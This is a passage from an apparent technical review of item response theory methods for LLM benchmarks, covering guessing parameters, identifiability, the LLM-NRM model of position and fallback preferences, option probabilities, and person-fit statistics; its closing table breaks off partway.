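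Many items had unusually high guessing parameters. Zhou and colleagues took these as a warning of contamination, where the questions or answers may have been in the models' training data. This is plausible, since a weak model that has memorised an answer will get a hard item right. But if the weak models favoured the same letter, that would also produce high values on items where that letter is correct, and so would luck.

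Each item has only 12 right-or-wrong marks, so luck matters. Zhou and colleagues deliberately included four weaker models, such as Gemma-2B and Vicuna-7B, which supply most of the evidence about c. If four models guess independently and evenly among four options, at least three of them will be right on 5.1% of items. If they guessed this way on all 14,042 MMLU items, about 700 items would have a raw success rate of 75% or more among these models. PSN-IRT probably pulls such extreme values toward the middle, but it can't separate lucky guesses from memorised answers.

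Comparing the average c across key letters is a simple test of the letter-based explanation. A model's fallback probabilities add up to one, so a habit can raise c at one letter only by lowering it at others. There is no obvious reason for contamination to favour items keyed C. If c is high for C-keyed items and low for the rest, a shared habit is the better explanation. If c is equally high at all four letters, a letter habit can't be the cause.

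This comparison works even though the individual estimates are poor, because averaging removes most of the noise. If four models guessed evenly among the letters on 14,042 items they could not solve, the averages for two letters would typically differ by about half a percentage point by chance. In the example where two models always answer C, the gap would be 50 points. Zhou and colleagues do not make this comparison in their main analysis. An evaluator could also reorder the options and fit the model again. A high c caused by a letter habit would move to the items whose correct answer was now at that letter, while one caused by a memorised fact would mostly stay with its item.

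Their ranking of benchmarks is another reason for caution. HumanEval, in which models write programs, has a higher average guessing parameter (c) than GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option science questions, although hardly any program passes its tests by luck. Across the 11 benchmarks, a benchmark's easiness and its average c have a rank correlation of 0.85. This is partly because the three easiest benchmarks are multiple-choice, but HumanEval's position suggests that c also reflects, to some extent, how easy the items are.

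### Why c is hard to estimate

The guessing parameter c is known to be hard to estimate for easy items, because few respondents are weak enough to show where the curve levels off. For example, suppose one version of an item has a = 1.5, b = 0 and c = 0.25, and another has a = 1.4, b = −0.35 and no guessing. Their curves differ by less than one percentage point at every ability above 0, but at ability −2 the probabilities of a correct answer are 29% and 9%. Responses from a panel without very weak models would not distinguish the two versions, however many strong models it contained.

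A deeper problem is that two sets of parameters may give exactly the same chances for every respondent. Statisticians then call the parameters *unidentified*, and no amount of data can decide between the two sets. Maris and Bechger (2009), in *On interpreting the model parameters for the three parameter logistic model*, showed that this happens when all the items have the same discrimination. With a = 1, the three-parameter curve can be written as

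P = (e^θ + c e^b)/(e^θ + e^b).

If we add a small number ℓ to every respondent's e^θ and subtract ℓ from both e^b and c e^b for every item, the abilities, difficulties and guessing parameters all change. The probabilities stay the same, because the additions and subtractions cancel in both the numerator and the denominator. The table shows the effect of ℓ = 0.25 on two items and two respondents.

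| | Original values | New values |
|---|---|---|
| Item 1: difficulty, c | 0, 0.25 | −0.29, 0 |
| Item 2: difficulty, c | 1, 0.25 | 0.90, 0.17 |
| Abilities of the weak and strong respondents | −1, 1 | −0.48, 1.09 |
| Weak respondent's chances on items 1 and 2 | 45%, 34% | 45%, 34% |
| Strong respondent's chances on items 1 and 2 | 80%, 62.5% | 80%, 62.5% |

According to the original values, respondents guess equally well on both items. According to the new ones, nobody guesses on item 1.

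Maris and Bechger illustrate the consequence with two imaginary psychometricians, George and Frederick, who analyse the same test. Fewer students have very low scores than a simple model without guessing predicts. George concludes that the weakest students never took the test, while Frederick concludes that students guessed. Both models fit the answers perfectly, so the answers can't show who is right. Letting students say "don't know" could in principle show this, because the two explanations predict different use of that option. The same could work for language models, provided they recognise when they don't know the answer.

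Discriminations are rarely all equal, and unequal ones can solve the problem. The parameters of the three-parameter model are identified, apart from the usual freedom to shift and stretch the scale, if at least four respondents have different abilities and at least two items have different discriminations. As Noventa, Ye and colleagues (2024) explain in *On the Identifiability of 3- and 4-Parameter Item Response Theory Models*, this result comes from Wu's 2016 correction of a theorem in *On the Unidentifiability of the Fixed-Effects 3PL Model* (San Martín, González and Tuerlinckx, 2014). The original theorem went too far in stating that unequal discriminations don't solve the problem and that the item parameters have no empirical interpretation. For the four-parameter model, the corresponding result also requires the evaluator to know either the lower or the upper limits in advance. PSN-IRT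 estimates both, so the result doesn't guarantee that its parameters are identified.

Identification means only that an evaluator who knew every success probability exactly could work out c. Twelve marks per item give only rough estimates of those probabilities, and when discriminations are nearly equal, many combinations of parameters still fit almost equally well.

Models with a common ancestor or similar training data tend to miss the same items and may choose the same letter disproportionately often, which reduces the effective size of an already small panel. If the correctness of any two of the four weak models has a correlation of 0.5, their average success rate is only as precise as one from 1.6 independent models.

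Zhou and colleagues checked the stability of their estimates by refitting PSN-IRT to random subsets of the items. The guessing parameters (c) correlated at 0.83 to 0.88 with those from the full set. But each refit used the same 12 language models, so a shared preference for one answer letter or a lucky guess would have reappeared every time. An evaluator has to refit with different language models to find out whether c is a property of the item.

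### Results from larger panels

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used a panel of 114 models, leaving out near-duplicates so that no two models' patterns of right and wrong answers had a correlation of 0.8 or more. They then fitted the four-parameter model in two stages. In the first, they estimated the models' abilities using only items on which stronger models tended to do better, with c fixed at chance (one half or one quarter, depending on the number of options) and d fixed at 1. In the second, they held those abilities fixed and estimated all four parameters separately for each item.

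Holding c fixed in the first stage prevents the trade-off between c and ability seen in the example of George and Frederick, but it doesn't remove the effect of a letter habit. If most of the weak models fall back on answer C, then in the first stage their extra correct answers will make C-keyed items look easier than they are, and in the second stage those items will still get a high c. The limit on correlations doesn't exclude shared habits either, since two models can favour the same letter and still solve quite different items.

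In the second stage, the freely estimated upper limit, d, was often near the edge of its range. Of 19,164 items, 12,357 had an upper limit above 0.999 and 151 had one below 0.001. Land and Bikel therefore compared how well two fixed values of d explained the answers, rather than ranking items by their estimated d.

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) checked c directly in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* They fitted the three-parameter model to responses from about 100 language models with fewer than 20 billion parameters, separately for each language version of two benchmarks. The benchmarks were MGSM, with 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages, and Global MMLU, with 400 multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages.

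For MGSM, Dhar and colleagues also split the panel into random halves of 51 models and estimated the parameters from each half. The two sets of guessing parameters had an average rank correlation of 0.71. Between languages, the average correlation for guessing parameters was 0.35 for MGSM and 0.36 for Global MMLU, compared with about 0.10 for discrimination parameters. Dhar and colleagues conclude that some items have a minimum chance of success that remains after translation.

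c therefore captures something reproducible, but it may not be guessing. MGSM has no options to choose from, and a random number is almost never the right answer, so if c is consistent there, it probably reflects another property of the items, such as how easy they are for weak models. On Global MMLU, models' habit of favouring one letter could produce agreement between languages. If the translators kept the options in order, an item whose correct answer is C has that answer in all seven languages, and weak models that favour C would raise the item's c in each of them. Dhar and colleagues did not report the split-half check for Global MMLU, where it would have been more useful. Even there, models in both random halves of the panel could share the same habit, so keeping each model family within one half would be better.

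Other results in the same study show that the three-parameter model is fragile. When Dhar and colleagues fitted it by two methods, the two sets of guessing parameters had a rank correlation of 0.72, but the two sets of difficulties had a rank correlation of −0.06. They attributed the disagreement to one method, in which prior assumptions overwhelmed the data, and used the other. Including the guessing parameter c also made it harder to choose informative items. On Global MMLU, when a subset was chosen by difficulty and discrimination, its ranking of new models had a typical rank correlation of 0.78 with the full set's ranking. When c was also used to choose the subset, the correlation fell to 0.69. Dhar and colleagues consider even 100 models too few to test the guessing parameter of a single item.

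### Guessing as a property of the respondent

Psychometricians have also tried moving the guess from the item to the person. In the ability-based model of San Martín, del Pino and De Boeck, a respondent who fails to solve an item guesses correctly with probability

g = 1/(1 + exp(−(αθ + γ))),

where γ belongs to the item and α says how much ability helps with guessing. If α is zero, g is the same for everyone, as in the three-parameter model. With α = 0.228 and a γ that gives 25% at ability 0, the chance of a correct guess is 21% at ability −1 and 30% at ability 1.

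They fitted this model to tests taken by Chilean tenth-graders, using four samples of 2,000 students for each subject. In the language test, ability clearly helped with guessing, but only about a fifth as much as it helped with solving. In mathematics, α was close to zero, and only one of the four samples gave a significant value. Partial knowledge probably explains the difference, since a student who half understands a text can rule out some options, but a student who can't do a calculation often can't rule out any.

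Language models have partial knowledge too, as Phi-3-mini did on the radiator question. An ability-based g can allow for this on average, but two models of equal ability would still have the same g on any given item, even if one favoured A and the other D.

*Modeling person guessing as a random effect* (2026) adds a guessing tendency that can differ between people of the same ability. In simulations, this model recovered the true item parameters better than the three-parameter model did. However, the simulated answers came from the new model, which gave it an advantage. It would also fail to detect a language model that always picks the same letter, such as C, because on a balanced benchmark that strategy is right as often overall as guessing evenly among the letters.

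What a fixed strategy calls for is a guess that depends on both the respondent and the key. For model m and an item with its key at position j, the mixture formula suggests

P = p + (1 − p) r_mj,

where p is the two-parameter curve and r_mj is the probability that model m falls back on position j. For a model that always answers C, p is zero, r_mC is 1 and the other values are zero, which reproduces its results exactly. For 12 models on the four-option MMLU, this takes 36 free guessing parameters, since each model's four must add up to one. The three-parameter model takes 14,042.

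This version also rules out the trade-off that Maris and Bechger found. Shifting the parameters as they do would make the chance of a correct guess vary with difficulty among items with the same key letter, which the formula doesn't allow. But the formula treats all unsolved items alike, so a tempting distractor would still distort the results. Fei and colleagues likewise object that c can't vary between language models or describe a distribution of fallback answers, and they give each model its own fallback distribution.

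### Response time and its substitutes

The models so far estimate guessing only from whether answers are right or wrong. Another approach treats the answers as a mixture of guesses and attempts to solve the item, and uses other evidence to tell them apart. When people take a test on a computer, that evidence is often response time, since someone who answers a long question in two seconds probably hasn't read it.

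Wise and DeMars (2006), in *An Application of Item Response Time*, built this into the *effort-moderated model*. Each item has a time threshold. Let e be 1 if the person took longer than the threshold and 0 otherwise. Then

P = e × three-parameter curve + (1 − e)/K.

The effort-moderated model treats fast answers as uninformative about ability. Wise and DeMars found that it fitted better than the ordinary three-parameter model, estimated item parameters more accurately, and produced scores that agreed better with other measures of proficiency. *Modeling student test-taking motivation in the context of an adaptive achievement test* (2016) compared several models of unmotivated test-takers with students' actual behavior, and only the effort-moderated model was consistent with the data.

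A version for language models would need to set the chance of a correct fallback to r_mj instead of 1/K, and to replace response time with another measure. A model that answers with a single letter and no reasoning does the same amount of computation whether or not it knows the answer, so differences in response time come mostly from prompt length and server load.

Reasoning length, the obvious substitute, is an unreliable sign of guessing. A model may skip reasoning because an item is easy, as GPT-6 Astra seems to have done in Bayram's test. A rule that treated answers without reasoning as guesses would have discarded that model's best answers. Long reasoning doesn't prove that a model solved the item either, since it can use up its reasoning budget and then fall back on a letter.

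Comparing a model's reasoning length on each item with that of other models of similar ability might work better. If most of them reason at length about an item and one answers almost at once, that answer is more suspicious than a quick answer to an easy item. To check this, an evaluator could run the items with their options in several orders, find the answers that keep the same letter when the options are reordered, and see whether unusually short or long reasoning predicts them.

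The gap in probability between a model's two leading options currently has better support, since Ok and colleagues found that it is usually smaller on items where the model's answer changes with the order of the options. An evaluator could use a small gap in place of a fast response, at least when the model's option probabilities are available. But a small gap shows only that the model was nearly undecided. A model that puts almost all its probability on C whenever it doesn't know the answer will have a large gap on the items where it guesses, so the evaluator would still have to check whether the model's answer follows the content when the options are reordered.

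## Models of which option is chosen

The three-parameter model and related models predict only whether an answer is right or wrong, so they treat the three wrong options on a four-option item as the same result. Suppose two language models miss the same 100 items, all keyed A. One answers C every time, and the other spreads its answers over B, C and D. Scored as right or wrong, their answers to these items are identical. Statistical models of the chosen option keep the difference, but they have to separate the effects of an option's content and its position, since a respondent may choose a wrong option because of either.

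### Bock's nominal response model

Bock (1972), in *Estimating item parameters and latent ability when responses are scored*, gave every option a curve of its own. In this *nominal response model*, option k has a slope a_k and an intercept v_k, and a respondent of ability θ chooses it with probability

P_k = exp(a_k θ + v_k)/(sum of exp(a_j θ + v_j) over all options j).

The intercept measures how attractive the option is at ability 0, and the slope measures how its attraction changes with ability. Adding the same number to every intercept, or to every slope, does not change the probabilities, so the usual convention is to make each set sum to zero. With only two options, the formula reduces to the two-parameter curve, whose discrimination is the difference between the two slopes.

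Fei and colleagues illustrate the idea with a school science item whose correct answer is the Sun. Saturn is a plausible distractor that attracts language models with partial knowledge. Suppose a simplified version has three options: the Sun, with a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0; Saturn, with a slope of 0 and an intercept of 0.5; and a third option, with a slope of −1 and an intercept of −0.5.

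| Ability | The Sun (correct) | Saturn | Remaining option |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2% | 26% | 72% |
| 0 | 31% | 51% | 19% |
| 2 | 81% | 18% | 1% |

A wrong answer of "Saturn" is therefore evidence of middling ability, while the other wrong answer is evidence of low ability.

Bock fitted the model to 20 vocabulary items answered by a large sample of people. Using which option each person chose made the ability estimates substantially more precise for people below the median. It made little difference above the median, because strong respondents make few errors to learn from.

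The nominal model handles guessing badly. As ability falls, the probability of choosing the option with the lowest slope approaches 1. In the example, a respondent of ability −4 would choose the remaining option 95% of the time, although very weak respondents might be expected to guess. Like the three-parameter model, it also assigns the same probabilities to respondents of equal ability, whatever letters they favour.

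### The "don't know" state

In 1984 the psychometricians David Thissen and Lynne Steinberg added a hidden state to deal with guessing. Kreitchmann, Abad and Ponsoda (2018), in *A Two-Dimensional Multiple-Choice Model Accounting for Omissions*, set out how it works. A respondent either thinks that one of the K options is correct or has no idea. These K + 1 states have probabilities T_1 to T_K and T_0, which follow Bock's formula. A respondent in the "don't know" state picks option k with probability d_k, so

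P_k = T_k + T_0 d_k.

The d_k add up to one. If the "don't know" state has the lowest slope, T_0 approaches one as ability falls, and the answers of the weakest respondents approach the distribution d_k. The d_k for the correct option then acts as the guessing parameter, and the other values describe which wrong options respondents guess. An evaluator can also test whether guesses are spread evenly across the options. In *Application of the BS Model to a Science Test*, de Ayala (2009) tests this for four-option items by fixing every d_k at one quarter and comparing the fit with that of the less constrained model.

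Like the guessing parameter, d_k is a property of the item. If half of the models in a panel fall back on A and the other half on C, the fitted guesses on every item would be split evenly between A and C, even though no model splits its guesses. The d_k are also hard to estimate, again because few respondents are weak enough. Kreitchmann and colleagues simulated tests with 500 to 2,000 people and recovered the d_k less accurately than the slopes and intercepts. The ability estimates were little affected, but an evaluator looking for a fallback strategy needs the d_k themselves.

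Their own extension does let one habit vary between people. A respondent in the "don't know" state leaves the item blank with probability 1/(1 + exp(−ξ)), where ξ is that person's tendency to omit answers. In the simulations, ξ was estimated least precisely for the most able people, because they are seldom in the "don't know" state and so provide little evidence of what they do there. The same problem affects any parameter that describes how an individual responds when they don't know the answer.

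Other models differ on what respondents do when they don't know the answer. In *The Nedelsky model for multiple choice items* (2003), respondents rule out the options they recognise as wrong and guess at random among the rest. DeCarlo (2021), in *A Signal Detection Model for Multiple-Choice Exams*, treats the correct option as a signal among noise. Respondents either know or don't know each item, and they choose the option that seems most plausible, so even a guess depends on the content of the options. DeCarlo (2024), in *Fused SDT/IRT Models for Mixed-Format Exams*, links this model to an IRT model for open-ended questions through the probability of knowing. This could be useful for language models, since open-ended questions have no option letters to favour.

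Lee and Jo (2026), in *Microstate Response Model*, show that many of these models share one structure, in which each visible answer is the sum of several hidden reasons for giving it. For the three-parameter model, with guessing parameter c, the hidden reasons have the weights

- solving the item: 1
- failing and guessing correctly: c × exp(−a(θ − b))
- failing and guessing wrongly: (1 − c) × exp(−a(θ − b)).

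The chance of a correct answer is the sum of the first two weights divided by the sum of all three. Lee and Jo acknowledge that, because the model is flexible, the answers only partly identify the hidden reasons.

### LLM-NRM step by step

Fei and colleagues adapted Bock's model to language models under the name *LLM-NRM*. It starts from the probabilities that a language model gives to the option letters, rescaled to add up to one. Each item has slopes and intercepts, as in Bock's model, and each language model has an ability θ and three further characteristics.

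The *sharpness* h is a positive number that says how concentrated the model's probabilities are. Two models may rank the options in the same order, but one may put 90% on its favourite and the other 50%. The *position vector* δ has one number for each place in the list and describes a preference that is present on every item. Together they give each option the score

u_k = h × (a_k θ + v_k + δ_k).

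Next comes a *gate*, G, which opens when an item is too difficult for the model. Bock's model has no single number for difficulty, so Fei and colleagues construct one, b, from the slopes and intercepts:

b = (log of the summed exp(v_k) of the wrong options − v of the correct option)/(slope of the correct option − average slope of the wrong options).

The average gives each wrong option a weight proportional to exp(v_k). The result approximates the ability at which a right answer is as likely as a wrong one. It becomes unstable when the slope of the correct option is close to that of the distractors, because the denominator is then close to zero. With two constants, w and κ, that are the same for all models and items,

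G = 1/(1 + exp(−w + κ(θ − b))).

G is close to 0 when ability far exceeds difficulty and close to 1 when difficulty far exceeds ability. The *fallback vector* ρ, again with one number per place, describes what the language model chooses when the gate is open. The final probability of option k is proportional to

exp((1 − G) u_k + G ρ_k).

Older statistical models also separate random responding from responding by ability. *General mixture item response models with different item response structures* describes *HYBRID* models, which sort respondents into classes, and in some classes the answers don't depend on ability. LLM-NRM instead lets the same respondent use the content to answer an easy item and answer a hard one without it.

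### One model on three items

Suppose a language model of ability 0 has a slight general preference for A and a strong fallback on C. Its position vector is 0.9 for A and −0.3 for every other place, and its fallback vector is 3 for C and −1 for every other place. Let h = 1, w = 0 and κ = 1.

The correct answer to all three items is B, which has a slope of 1.5, while each distractor has a slope of −0.5. The items differ only in their intercepts. On the easy item, B has an intercept of 3.75 and each distractor −1.25. The values are 0.75 and −0.25 on the medium item, and −2.25 and 0.75 on the hard one.

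| Item | Difficulty b | Gate G | A | B (correct) | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −1.95 | 0.12 | 3.4% | 93.5% | 1.9% | 1.2% |
| Medium | 0.05 | 0.51 | 14.7% | 13.4% | 63.7% | 8.2% |
| Hard | 2.05 | 0.89 | 3.1% | 1.9% | 92.4% | 2.7% |

On the easy item, the answer depends on the content, and neither preference matters much. On the hard item, the model almost always chooses C. Moving the correct answer to the hard item from B to C would raise the chance of a right answer from 1.9% to 88.6%. If the gate were kept shut, the model would choose A on 62% of such hard items, because the position vector would then be the only preference affecting its choice.

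LLM-NRM blends the scores of the two processes, whereas the mixture formula for accuracy blends their probabilities, so G is not the share of answers that are guesses. Blending probabilities on the medium item would give C 54.6% instead of 63.7%. Blending scores has the advantage of letting content and habit affect the same answer, as they did when Phi-3-mini partly recognised "heat" but still chose the option at A.

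### How well the model predicts answers

Fei and colleagues fitted LLM-NRM to 189 language models and 31,554 items from 14 benchmarks, each item with two to ten options. The language models had 70 million to 235 billion parameters and dated from early 2019 to May 2026. In each of five rounds, the researchers held out a different fifth of the model–item pairs and tested the fitted LLM-NRM's predictions on them.

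Fei and colleagues also compared the ability estimates for 48 of the language models with the rankings on Arena.ai, where people vote between two models' answers to open-ended prompts. The table shows the results, with a dash where they report no figure.

| Statistical model | Right or wrong predicted | Option predicted | Rank correlation with Arena.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-parameter | 81.63% | 63.73% | 0.857 |
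| Four-parameter | 82.32% | 64.27% | 0.885 |
| Nominal, using option probabilities | 81.61% | 65.67% | 0.766 |
| Nominal, using only the top option | 81.49% | 66.98% | 0.831 |
| LLM-NRM | 83.95% | 70.70% | 0.920 |
| LLM-NRM without gate and fallback vector | 83.80% | 70.54% | – |
| LLM-NRM without sharpness | 83.83% | 70.42% | – |
| LLM-NRM without position vector | 83.82% | 70.56% | – |

LLM-NRM predicted the chosen option 3.7 points more often than the better of the two ordinary nominal models. Its ability estimates also agreed best with the human votes. Both ordinary nominal models ranked the language models worse than plain accuracy did, which had a correlation of 0.866 with the votes. Fei and colleagues had warned that a language model's habits distort the estimate of its ability if the statistical model does not account for them.

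Wrong answers contain information about ability. According to the fitted slopes, knowing which option a model chose gives on average 101% more Fisher information per item than knowing only whether it was right. Fei and colleagues estimated ability from incorrect answers alone, and the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.943 with the ranking from all the data. Errors caused purely by a fixed habit would not contain this information, so many errors must depend on content. But the figure is an average over many models and doesn't rule out a strong habit in some of them.

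The last three rows of the table are harder to interpret. Removing the gate and fallback vector made right-or-wrong prediction only 0.15 points worse, though that is more than chance, since results varied by about 0.02 points across the five rounds. Removing sharpness or the position vector had a similarly small effect. Yet removing all three leaves the ordinary nominal model, which is 2.3 points worse at predicting right or wrong and 5.0 points worse at predicting the option, so the parts must largely be able to replace one another.

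The position vector could replace the fallback vector because a constant preference for one position already looks like a fallback on hard items. In the example, the preference for A adds 1.2 to A's score relative to each other position. When the gate is shut, A gets only 2% of the answers on the easy item, but the same preference gives A 52.5% on an item whose options are all equally attractive. The small loss in the test therefore means that good prediction is weak evidence for a separate fallback process, though it doesn't mean that language models lack fallback strategies.

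### What the fitted vectors can prove

An evaluator can only partly determine a model's habit directly from its vectors when the options are in one fixed order.

Suppose every language model in the panel prefers A by the same amount. LLM-NRM can describe this in two ways. Either each model has a position vector of 0.9 for A and −0.3 for each other place, or each has a position vector of zero and every item has an attractive option at A. More generally, we can add a number t_k to every model's δ_k and subtract it from every item's v_k without changing the sum v_k + δ_k or any score u_k.

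Only the gate prevents the two descriptions from being exactly equivalent. It uses the difficulty b, which depends on the intercepts, so moving a preference into the intercepts slightly changes when the gate opens. Whether the fit assigns a shared preference to the language models or to the items therefore depends on the assumed shape of the gate, which is a poor basis for a conclusion about behaviour. The data do show how the language models differ from one another. If one model's δ for A exceeds another's by 0.5, moving a shared preference into the intercepts leaves that difference unchanged.

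A shared fallback is also hard to establish. If all weak models tend to choose C on hard items, the fit can partly describe this by giving the options at C low slopes, as though weak models chose them for their content. For a single model, the fallback and position vectors may be impossible to separate. The gate rarely opens for a very strong model, so there is almost no data on its fallback vector. For a very weak model it opens on nearly every item, which leaves little data on the position vector. The fitting method pulls ability toward zero but not the vectors, so values estimated from little data could be extreme.

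Test writers don't make distractors equally tempting, on average, at every position, although assuming that they do would be one way to fix the shared part without new runs. Lions and colleagues (2021), in *The Position of Distractors in Multiple-Choice Test Items*, found that the strongest distractors tend to come before the weakest. Attali and Bar-Hillel (2001), in *Guess Where*, found that people who write a single question tend to hide the correct answer in the middle, and that people who answer one tend to look for it there. Both writers and answerers preferred the middle positions to the ends by up to 3 or 4 to 1. The answerers' preference can't be identified from a fixed order, since nearly everyone shares it.

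Reordering the options solves the problem, because the intercept then moves with the content while the position vector stays in place. Rotating the options, so that each moves down one place and the last moves to the top, is safer than reversing them. Under a rotation, a hidden shift t_k would go undetected only if it were equal at A and B, at B and C, and at C and D. It would then be the same at every position and could not represent a preference. Under a reversal, the shift only has to be equal at A and D and at B and C, so a preference for the middle over the ends would still go undetected. Rotating a sample of the items is enough, because the position vectors apply to all of them.

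Shuffling each item's options differently for each language model would also work and would require no extra prompts, but the models' ordinary scores would then come from different versions of the test. Neither method separates label preferences from position preferences.

Fei and colleagues present joint estimation as an alternative to running many orders that needs less computation, but they report neither the fitted vectors nor a test on reordered options. Their prediction test can't replace a test on reordered options, because the hidden answers came from the same items in the same order as the rest. A preference wrongly credited to the items would therefore predict them just as well. A direct test would be to fit LLM-NRM on the original order, move each intercept with its option's content, and predict the answers to a rotated version. If the predictions were better with the fitted vectors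 than with vectors of zero, the vectors would have captured real preferences for letters or places.

### Answers without reasoning

The probabilities in this study come from the first *token*, or piece of text, after the prompt, with step-by-step reasoning switched off. Almost all of the probability fell on the option letters, so the models were following the answer format. But in the position tests by Li and colleagues, reasoning before answering reduced the effect of answer position for most models, so a vector fitted to immediate answers probably overstates this effect in normal use.

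It also excludes many models. Takayama and Shimizu (2026) point out in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* that some providers don't release option probabilities, and that a model that reasons before it answers has no direct probability for each option at the start of its reply. Other providers release only the 20 most probable tokens, and Fei and colleagues gave a probability of zero to any option missing from that list.

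The loss is probably greatest in subjects that call for calculation. Takayama and Shimizu fitted a two-parameter model separately to each of the 57 MMLU subjects, mostly using option probabilities taken immediately after the prompt. The average discrimination was 1.933 for high-school government and politics but only 0.158 for high-school mathematics, where 121 of the 270 items had a fitted slope of zero, meaning that stronger models did no better on them than weaker ones. A model that can't do the calculation before answering can do little but guess or follow habit, so a fallback vector fitted to such items may be no guide to how the model answers after reasoning.

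### Option probabilities or final answers

Probabilities contain more detail than a single chosen letter, but using them doesn't always improve a statistical model. Zhang, Fei and colleagues, some of whom also worked on LLM-NRM, tested this on 79 language models in *The Masked Advantage* (June 2026). They fitted a one-parameter model, in which items differ only in difficulty, either to right-or-wrong answers or to the probability of the correct option. The right-or-wrong version predicted held-out responses better under both fitting methods they tried. They suggest that option probabilities are noisy and poorly calibrated, meaning that options given a 70% probability aren't correct 70% of the time.

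This is consistent with the results for LLM-NRM. The June study used only the probability of the correct option and ignored how the rest was divided among the distractors. It also had no sharpness parameter to allow for language models that spread their probability more widely than others. In the August study, too, the ordinary nominal model did better with top options than with probabilities, both at predicting the chosen option and at agreeing with the Arena.ai rankings. Probabilities seem to help only when the statistical model allows in some way for each language model's habits. It is unclear which allowance matters most, since LLM-NRM lost little when any one of its three parts was removed.

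In November, Takayama and Shimizu proposed using both kinds of data together. Their two-parameter model treats a probability of 0.7 for the correct option as seven tenths of a correct answer. It assumes that the average probability equals the average rate of correct answers for a given language model and item.

In simulations where this was true, adding 50 respondents with probabilities to 100 with only right-or-wrong answers improved the item estimates slightly more than adding another 100 with only right-or-wrong answers. But when right-or-wrong respondents were added to a panel that already had probabilities, the estimates at first got worse, because the method gave the noisier right-or-wrong data the same weight as the probabilities.

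Real data didn't satisfy the assumption. Takayama and Shimizu combined MMLU records for 6,544 model entries from two public leaderboards. One supplied option probabilities and the other right-or-wrong answers, and 22 models appeared on both. The right-or-wrong answers tended to give those models higher ability estimates. For example, a model that puts 60% on the correct option of every item scores 60% by its probabilities but 100% by its answers. When the researchers scored each model on its most probable option instead, accuracy was much closer to that on the second leaderboard, although some differences remained for individual models and subjects.

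The same difference affects how strong a fallback appears. Suppose that on every unsolved item a model puts 40% on C and 20% on each other option. Its probabilities show a moderate preference for C, but if it always outputs its most probable option, it answers C on every unsolved item. If it solves 20% of the items with certainty, its expected score on items where C is correct is 52% by probability and 100% by answer. To explain a published accuracy score, an evaluator needs to measure the preference in the answers, while the probabilities are better for detecting a weak preference before it affects many answers.

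The combined model cannot identify the favoured letter, because it uses only the probability of the correct option or whether the answer was right. LLM-NRM could be extended to do this by treating a reasoning model's final letter as a probability of 100% on that option, as in the top-option version of Bock's model. The reasoning model's sharpness would then be much higher than that of a model with recorded probabilities, so the two could be fitted together without the difference in format counting as a difference in ability. Fei and colleagues report a top-option version only for Bock's model, so it is not yet known how well LLM-NRM would work with final letters alone.

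## Person-fit statistics

LLM-NRM and Bock's model require a record of the option each language model chose, but many public records show only whether each answer was right. An evaluator can still check whether a language model's pattern of right and wrong answers is plausible for its ability. Suppose a language model has an 80% chance of solving an easy item and a 20% chance of solving a hard one. If it solves exactly one of the two, it should be the easy one 94% of the time. One reversal, in which it solves only the hard item, means little, but many reversals in one language model's answers are improbable at any ability.

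A *person-fit statistic* measures how poorly one respondent's pattern of right and wrong answers fits the pattern their ability predicts. Testing organisations use these statistics to look for people who guessed, copied or saw the questions in advance. A model that always answers C should also fit poorly, getting some hard questions right and some easy ones wrong.

### Guttman errors and the H^T coefficient

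A *Guttman error* is a pair of items in which the respondent got the harder one right and the easier one wrong. A respondent who gets r of J items right has no Guttman errors if those are the r easiest items, and the maximum number, r(J − r), if they are the r hardest.

If a test has eight items, ordered from easiest to hardest, with the key A C B D C A D B, a model that always answers C gets items 2 and 5 right. An error is a pair in which the model gets the harder item right and the easier one wrong. Item 2 forms one error, with item 1, and item 5 forms three, with items 1, 3 and 4. The total is 4 errors out of a possible 2 × 6 = 12. Two successes on random items would average 6 errors, so this constant answer looks more orderly than chance.

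The *H^T coefficient* compares a respondent with the other respondents and needs no ranking of the items. For each pair of respondents, the evaluator calculates the covariance of their marks (1 for right, 0 for wrong) across the items. It is positive if the two tend to succeed on the same items. Then

H^T = sum of one respondent's covariances with all the others / largest value this sum could have, given everyone's total scores.

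H^T lies between −1 and 1, and random answers give a value near zero, as Linacre (2012) explains in *A Comment on the HT Person Fit Statistic*. Suppose seven other models answered the eight items, with scores from 1 to 7, and each got exactly the easiest items right. The always-C model would then have an H^T of 0.33.

George Karabatsos compared 36 person-fit statistics in 2003 and found H^T the best overall at identifying unusual respondents, with a cutoff of 0.22. That cutoff does not flag the always-C model as unusual. Linacre suspects the right cutoff differs between data sets and suggests finding it by simulation.

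### Infit, outfit and l_z

Other statistics compare each answer with its predicted probability. The simplest way to predict this probability is with the *Rasch model*, the two-parameter curve with every discrimination equal to 1.

Let P_i be the predicted chance of success on item i, and let X_i be 1 if the respondent got the item right and 0 otherwise. The squared difference (X_i − P_i)² is large when the result was a surprise, and its expected value is P_i(1 − P_i). Two common statistics compare the squared differences with their expected values:

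- outfit = average over items of (X_i − P_i)²/(P_i(1 − P_i))
- infit = sum of (X_i − P_i)² / sum of P_i(1 − P_i).

Infit and outfit should both be close to 1. Higher values mean that the answers are more erratic than the Rasch model predicts, and lower values mean that they are more regular. A single unexpected answer on a very easy or very hard item can raise outfit sharply, because the denominator for that item is small. Infit gives such items less weight.

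The *l_z statistic* uses the probability of the whole pattern. The log-likelihood l is the logarithm of that probability:

l = sum of X_i log P_i + (1 − X_i) log(1 − P_i).

Subtracting its expected value and dividing by its standard deviation gives

l_z = (l − expected l)/(standard deviation of l).

A large negative l_z means the pattern is much less probable than a typical pattern at that ability. If w_i is the log-odds of success, log(P_i/(1 − P_i)), the numerator is the sum of (X_i − P_i)w_i and the variance is the sum of P_i(1 − P_i)w_i². A success therefore lowers l_z the most when P_i is very low.

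For the example, let the difficulties of the eight items run from −1.75 to 1.75 in steps of 0.5. Any model with two right answers then has an estimated ability of −1.40. The table compares the four constant answers, each of which gets two items right. The l_z* column gives a corrected version of l_z, explained below. The last column gives the chance that a respondent who fits the Rasch model and has two right answers makes at least as many Guttman errors.

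| Constant answer | Items right | Guttman errors | Infit | Outfit | l_z | l_z* | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 6 | 4 | 1.14 | 1.42 | −0.46 | −0.60 | 27% |
| B | 3 and 8 | 8 | 1.64 | 3.54 | −1.87 | −2.47 | 2.5% |
| C | 2 and 5 | 4 | 1.25 | 1.11 | −0.46 | −0.60 | 27% |
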